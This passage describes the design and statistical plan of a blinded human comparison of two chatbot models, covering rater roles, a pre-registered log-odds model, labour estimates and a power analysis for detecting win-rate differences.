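Participants click to record their reactions before they can forget them. Three comparison raters judge each pair, and their judgments determine the ranking. The error labellers explain the result. None of them sees both transcripts for the same scenario, so they are less likely to treat the task as a comparison. After the two-week repeats, the company asks the comparison raters to guess which model wrote each transcript.

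Before anyone starts, the company writes down that its main result will be the share of comparisons that A wins. It then fits the equation

log-odds that A wins = A's lead + side + γ × length difference + rater + scenario.

The side term is positive when A is on the left and equally negative when A is on the right. The rater and scenario terms allow for raters and scenarios that favour one model. The company should report A's lead both with and without the length term. If the winner differs between the two, collecting more votes won't resolve the difference.

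At the speeds in the earlier chatbot study, the 336 comparisons would take about 25 hours and the 240 sets of error labels about 61 hours. The conversations in that study were longer, so the actual times should be shorter. A company that only needs a ranking could skip the error labels and save most of the labour.

Three people judge each pair, so the 300 original comparisons are not independent. If votes on the same pair correlate at 0.3, the 300 are worth about 190 independent votes, and the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points. A would need a true win rate of about 60%, a lead of roughly 70 points on Arena's scale, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant win. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with the same reliability would take about 840 conversations. If A wins 54% of the comparisons in this study, the company should report that it could not tell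 the models apart.
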